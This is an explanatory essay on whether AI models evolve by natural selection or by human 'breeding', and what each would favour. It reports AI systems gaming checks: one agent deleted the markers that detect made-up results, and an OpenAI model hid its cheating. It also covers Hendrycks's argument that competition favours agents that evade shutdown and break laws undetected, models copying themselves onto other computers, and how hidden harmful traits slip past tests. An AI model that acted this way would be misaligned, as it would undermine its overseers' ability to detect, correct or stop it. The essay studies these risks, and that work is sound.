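AI models vary because developers train different ones and users adapt them with instructions, stored notes or further training. But the thousands of running copies of one model have identical weights, so selection cannot favor one over another. Copying errors supply much of the variation among organisms, whereas computers copy files almost perfectly. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask in *The Selfish Machine?* where the mutations would come from. So far, most of the variation comes from people trying to improve the models.

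AI models can inherit traits in several ways. A developer can copy a model's weights and continue training them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that developers already build on their most successful models and that rival companies imitate them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, adds that even a model trained from scratch inherits traits if its developers reuse a successful design or dataset.

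Models can also inherit traits from text that other models write. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before. A tendency to give harmful answers passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

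A model with two weights shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trait by training on unrelated outputs. Suppose the two models start with the same weights, and training the teacher to favour owls raises its weights by 0.2 and 0.1. On an unrelated question, each model's output is the sum of its two weights, so the teacher's output is now 0.3 higher than the student's. Gradient descent closes this gap by raising both of the student's weights, which also moves the student towards favouring owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that, if the two models start out the same, a small enough step of this kind never moves the student away from the teacher. The effect mostly disappeared when the models had different origins, because the same weight then affects each model differently.

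It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and adjusting a small set of added ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains customers' versions of its models, so this is hard to check for the GPT models that showed the effect most reliably. Heredity doesn't require the effect, because a student trained on a teacher's ordinary replies also picks up the style and mistakes visible in them.

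Which AI models succeed depends on use, funding and developers' decisions about what to keep. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many had grown attached to it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users' attachment kept the model in service longer, but the company still decided when to retire it. A popular model also runs on more machines, but those copies leave no descendants unless someone builds a new model from them.

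The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks concludes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that AI models already meet the conditions for evolution. This seems right, but it establishes very little about how much selection changes them. The Price equation separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes made to the successors. Suppose two models are equally common and score 4 and 6 for flattery, and developers base 60% of the next generation on the more flattering one. Selection raises the average from 5 to 5.2. If the developers then deliberately train every successor to flatter less, by 1 point, the average falls to 4.2, so the training has five times the effect of selection.

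Boudry and Friederich add that selection has less effect when improvements spread between unrelated models, as when companies borrow each other's ideas. Brooks points out that bacteria also take genes from distant lineages, which helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics. Borrowing makes it harder to say that one model outcompeted another, but it doesn't stop a useful trait from spreading and may well speed its spread.

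### Why competition might favour selfishness

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish in this sense, because the cubs' mothers are then ready to mate sooner.

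Hendrycks's argument starts with companies and governments that have to use the most effective AI agents or lose to rivals. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent with the rule "never break the law" can do, and more. It will do better whenever breaking the law helps, so people will copy it more. Agents that are hard to switch off will also tend to outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks doesn't expect kinship or mutual benefit to protect people, because AI agents would resemble each other more than they resemble humans and might eventually not need human help.

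Hendrycks's argument that competition produces selfish AI systems rests on evolutionary theory, not on an experiment. His historical evidence is that developers gave up programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for neural networks that work better but that nobody fully understands. This is good evidence that competition can override a safety property, but not that it produces selfishness. His definition of selfishness is also very broad. It includes an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, which would make the power loom selfish too.

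### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich answer that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. Animal breeding also meets the three conditions, but his prediction of selfishness comes from selection in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. On this view, an AI system is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Selection for usefulness differs from selection for self-copying, and a model that tried to copy itself would probably have fewer successors, because its developers would try to train the habit out.

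Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He thinks breeders under competitive pressure have little choice, since anyone who refuses to build the more effective agent loses to someone who will. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also favour safety, as it did in aviation, where passengers avoid airlines that crash. They grant that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing.

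The distinction between breeding and unguided selection matters a great deal for predicting traits, so Boudry and Friederich seem to have the stronger argument in this exchange. But their aviation example works partly because a crash is obvious. A breeder can select only on what tests reveal or customers notice, and an undesirable trait can spread if it helps a model score well.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might hide its selfishness to pass selection, but object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. The OpenAI model that learned to hide its cheating weakens their objection, because it needed no prior wish to survive. Gradient descent produced the concealment, so reproduction isn't necessary for it either.

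### Can breeders keep control?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI capable of open-ended Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control.

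*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, questions whether breeding AI is as safe as breeding livestock. It explains that farmers select for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape, while developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs became far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability alone doesn't produce a wish to escape. The comparison is not very reassuring, however, because language models, unlike chess programs, know a lot about people and computers.

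Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

They also argue that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a harmful trait gives a model 25% more successors, and developers discard any model in which they detect it. If tests catch an obvious form of the trait half the time, that form multiplies by 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 each round, relative to harmless models, and dies out. If they catch a hidden form only 10% of the time, it multiplies by 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 and spreads. If each form starts at one model per 100 harmless ones, then after ten rounds there are about 0.01 models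 with the obvious form and 3.2 with the hidden form per 100 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on how good the tests are. The hidden form would also die out if tests caught it more than 20% of the time.

Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, so many people besides the original developer now do the selecting. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry compares these people to the countless medieval villagers who bred crops and dogs, often without a plan, and argues that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. He is right that this selection isn't blind. But if most people who modify models want the same thing, such as an agent that earns money, their tastes may not vary enough to make a single direction less likely.

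### Populations that reproduce

Experiments with simpler programs support the warning about unguided selection. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a shared computer memory, with occasional errors. The original program had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. These strategies evolved without anyone rewarding them, in programs that had nothing like a mind.

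Neural networks can form lineages too. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes 24 runs of a grid in which neural networks control the living cells, with no training and no objective. In most runs where cells died on schedule, new cells that inherited from earlier ones kept replacing them, and the population stayed roughly stable and genetically diverse for 1,000 generations. In one run without scheduled death, cells filled the grid and settled into fixed colonies. Turnover seems to help keep such a population changing, but the experiment doesn't show that selection would give these networks any of the predicted mental traits.

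So far, people have mostly controlled selection in populations of language-model agents. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own programs while the underlying language model stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents and is more likely to choose those that do well on programming tests as parents. The best agent's score on one test rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers used a score meant to discourage agents from making up results, one agent raised its score by removing the markers used to detect made-up results. This was a small case of evasion in a system that Boudry correctly classes as domesticated, since people chose the tests.

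In late 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested cooperation among AI agents. Agents could give away resources, which were worth twice as much to the recipient, and could see some of the others' past behavior. The richer half survived each generation, and newcomers based their strategies on the survivors'. Over the generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, but those running on GPT-4o did not. The same selection rule had different results in different models, all of which had already learned about generosity from human text.

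Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could set up running copies of themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models broke into other computers to copy themselves. They agree that this ability isn't yet a product of evolution. Evolution requires inexact copies, so it could begin if copies changed their own instructions and kept the changes. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose checking each system for five properties: copying itself, keeping changes, producing variation, facing selection and having access to the outside world.

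### What each kind of selection would favour

The table applies the earlier arguments about each trait to AI agents. It is reasoning, not a set of experimental results.

| Trait | Breeding by people | Selection without a chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Sociality | Working well with users and with other agents on shared tasks | Helping close copies, and helping others only if they repay it |
| Communication | Clear messages, where people check them | Honest signals between copies, and deception where interests conflict |
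| Theory of mind | Working out what users want and know | Predicting rivals, and people who might delete the agent |
| Curiosity | Exploration that improves results people measure | Exploration that helps a lineage find computers, energy or ways to spread |

The entries on communication have the most support because they match how Floreano's robots evolved to signal. Hamilton's rule also gives a fairly strong reason to expect exact copies to help each other.

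Theory of mind is a less certain prediction, because manipulation doesn't require it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, changes the behaviour of mammals. Hendrycks describes a parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Unguided selection could likewise produce simple programs that exploit people without understanding them. It might also remove resource-intensive abilities that agents inherited from training, much as Tierra's parasites lost their copying code.

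Self-preservation differs most between AI models that people choose to copy and those that spread without anyone choosing. People have little use for the trait in the models they select, but when no one is choosing, agents that avoid deletion leave more copies, almost by definition. Boudry accepts that such agents would be hard to eradicate, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Whether that comparison holds depends on how capable the agents are, since ordinary viruses can't plan.

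Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have also suggested that selection might eventually act on people and AI together. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to the merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. The idea is openly speculative, and people and AI lack the reproductive bottleneck that binds those partners, because people can still have children without AI, and a company can copy a model without its users having children.
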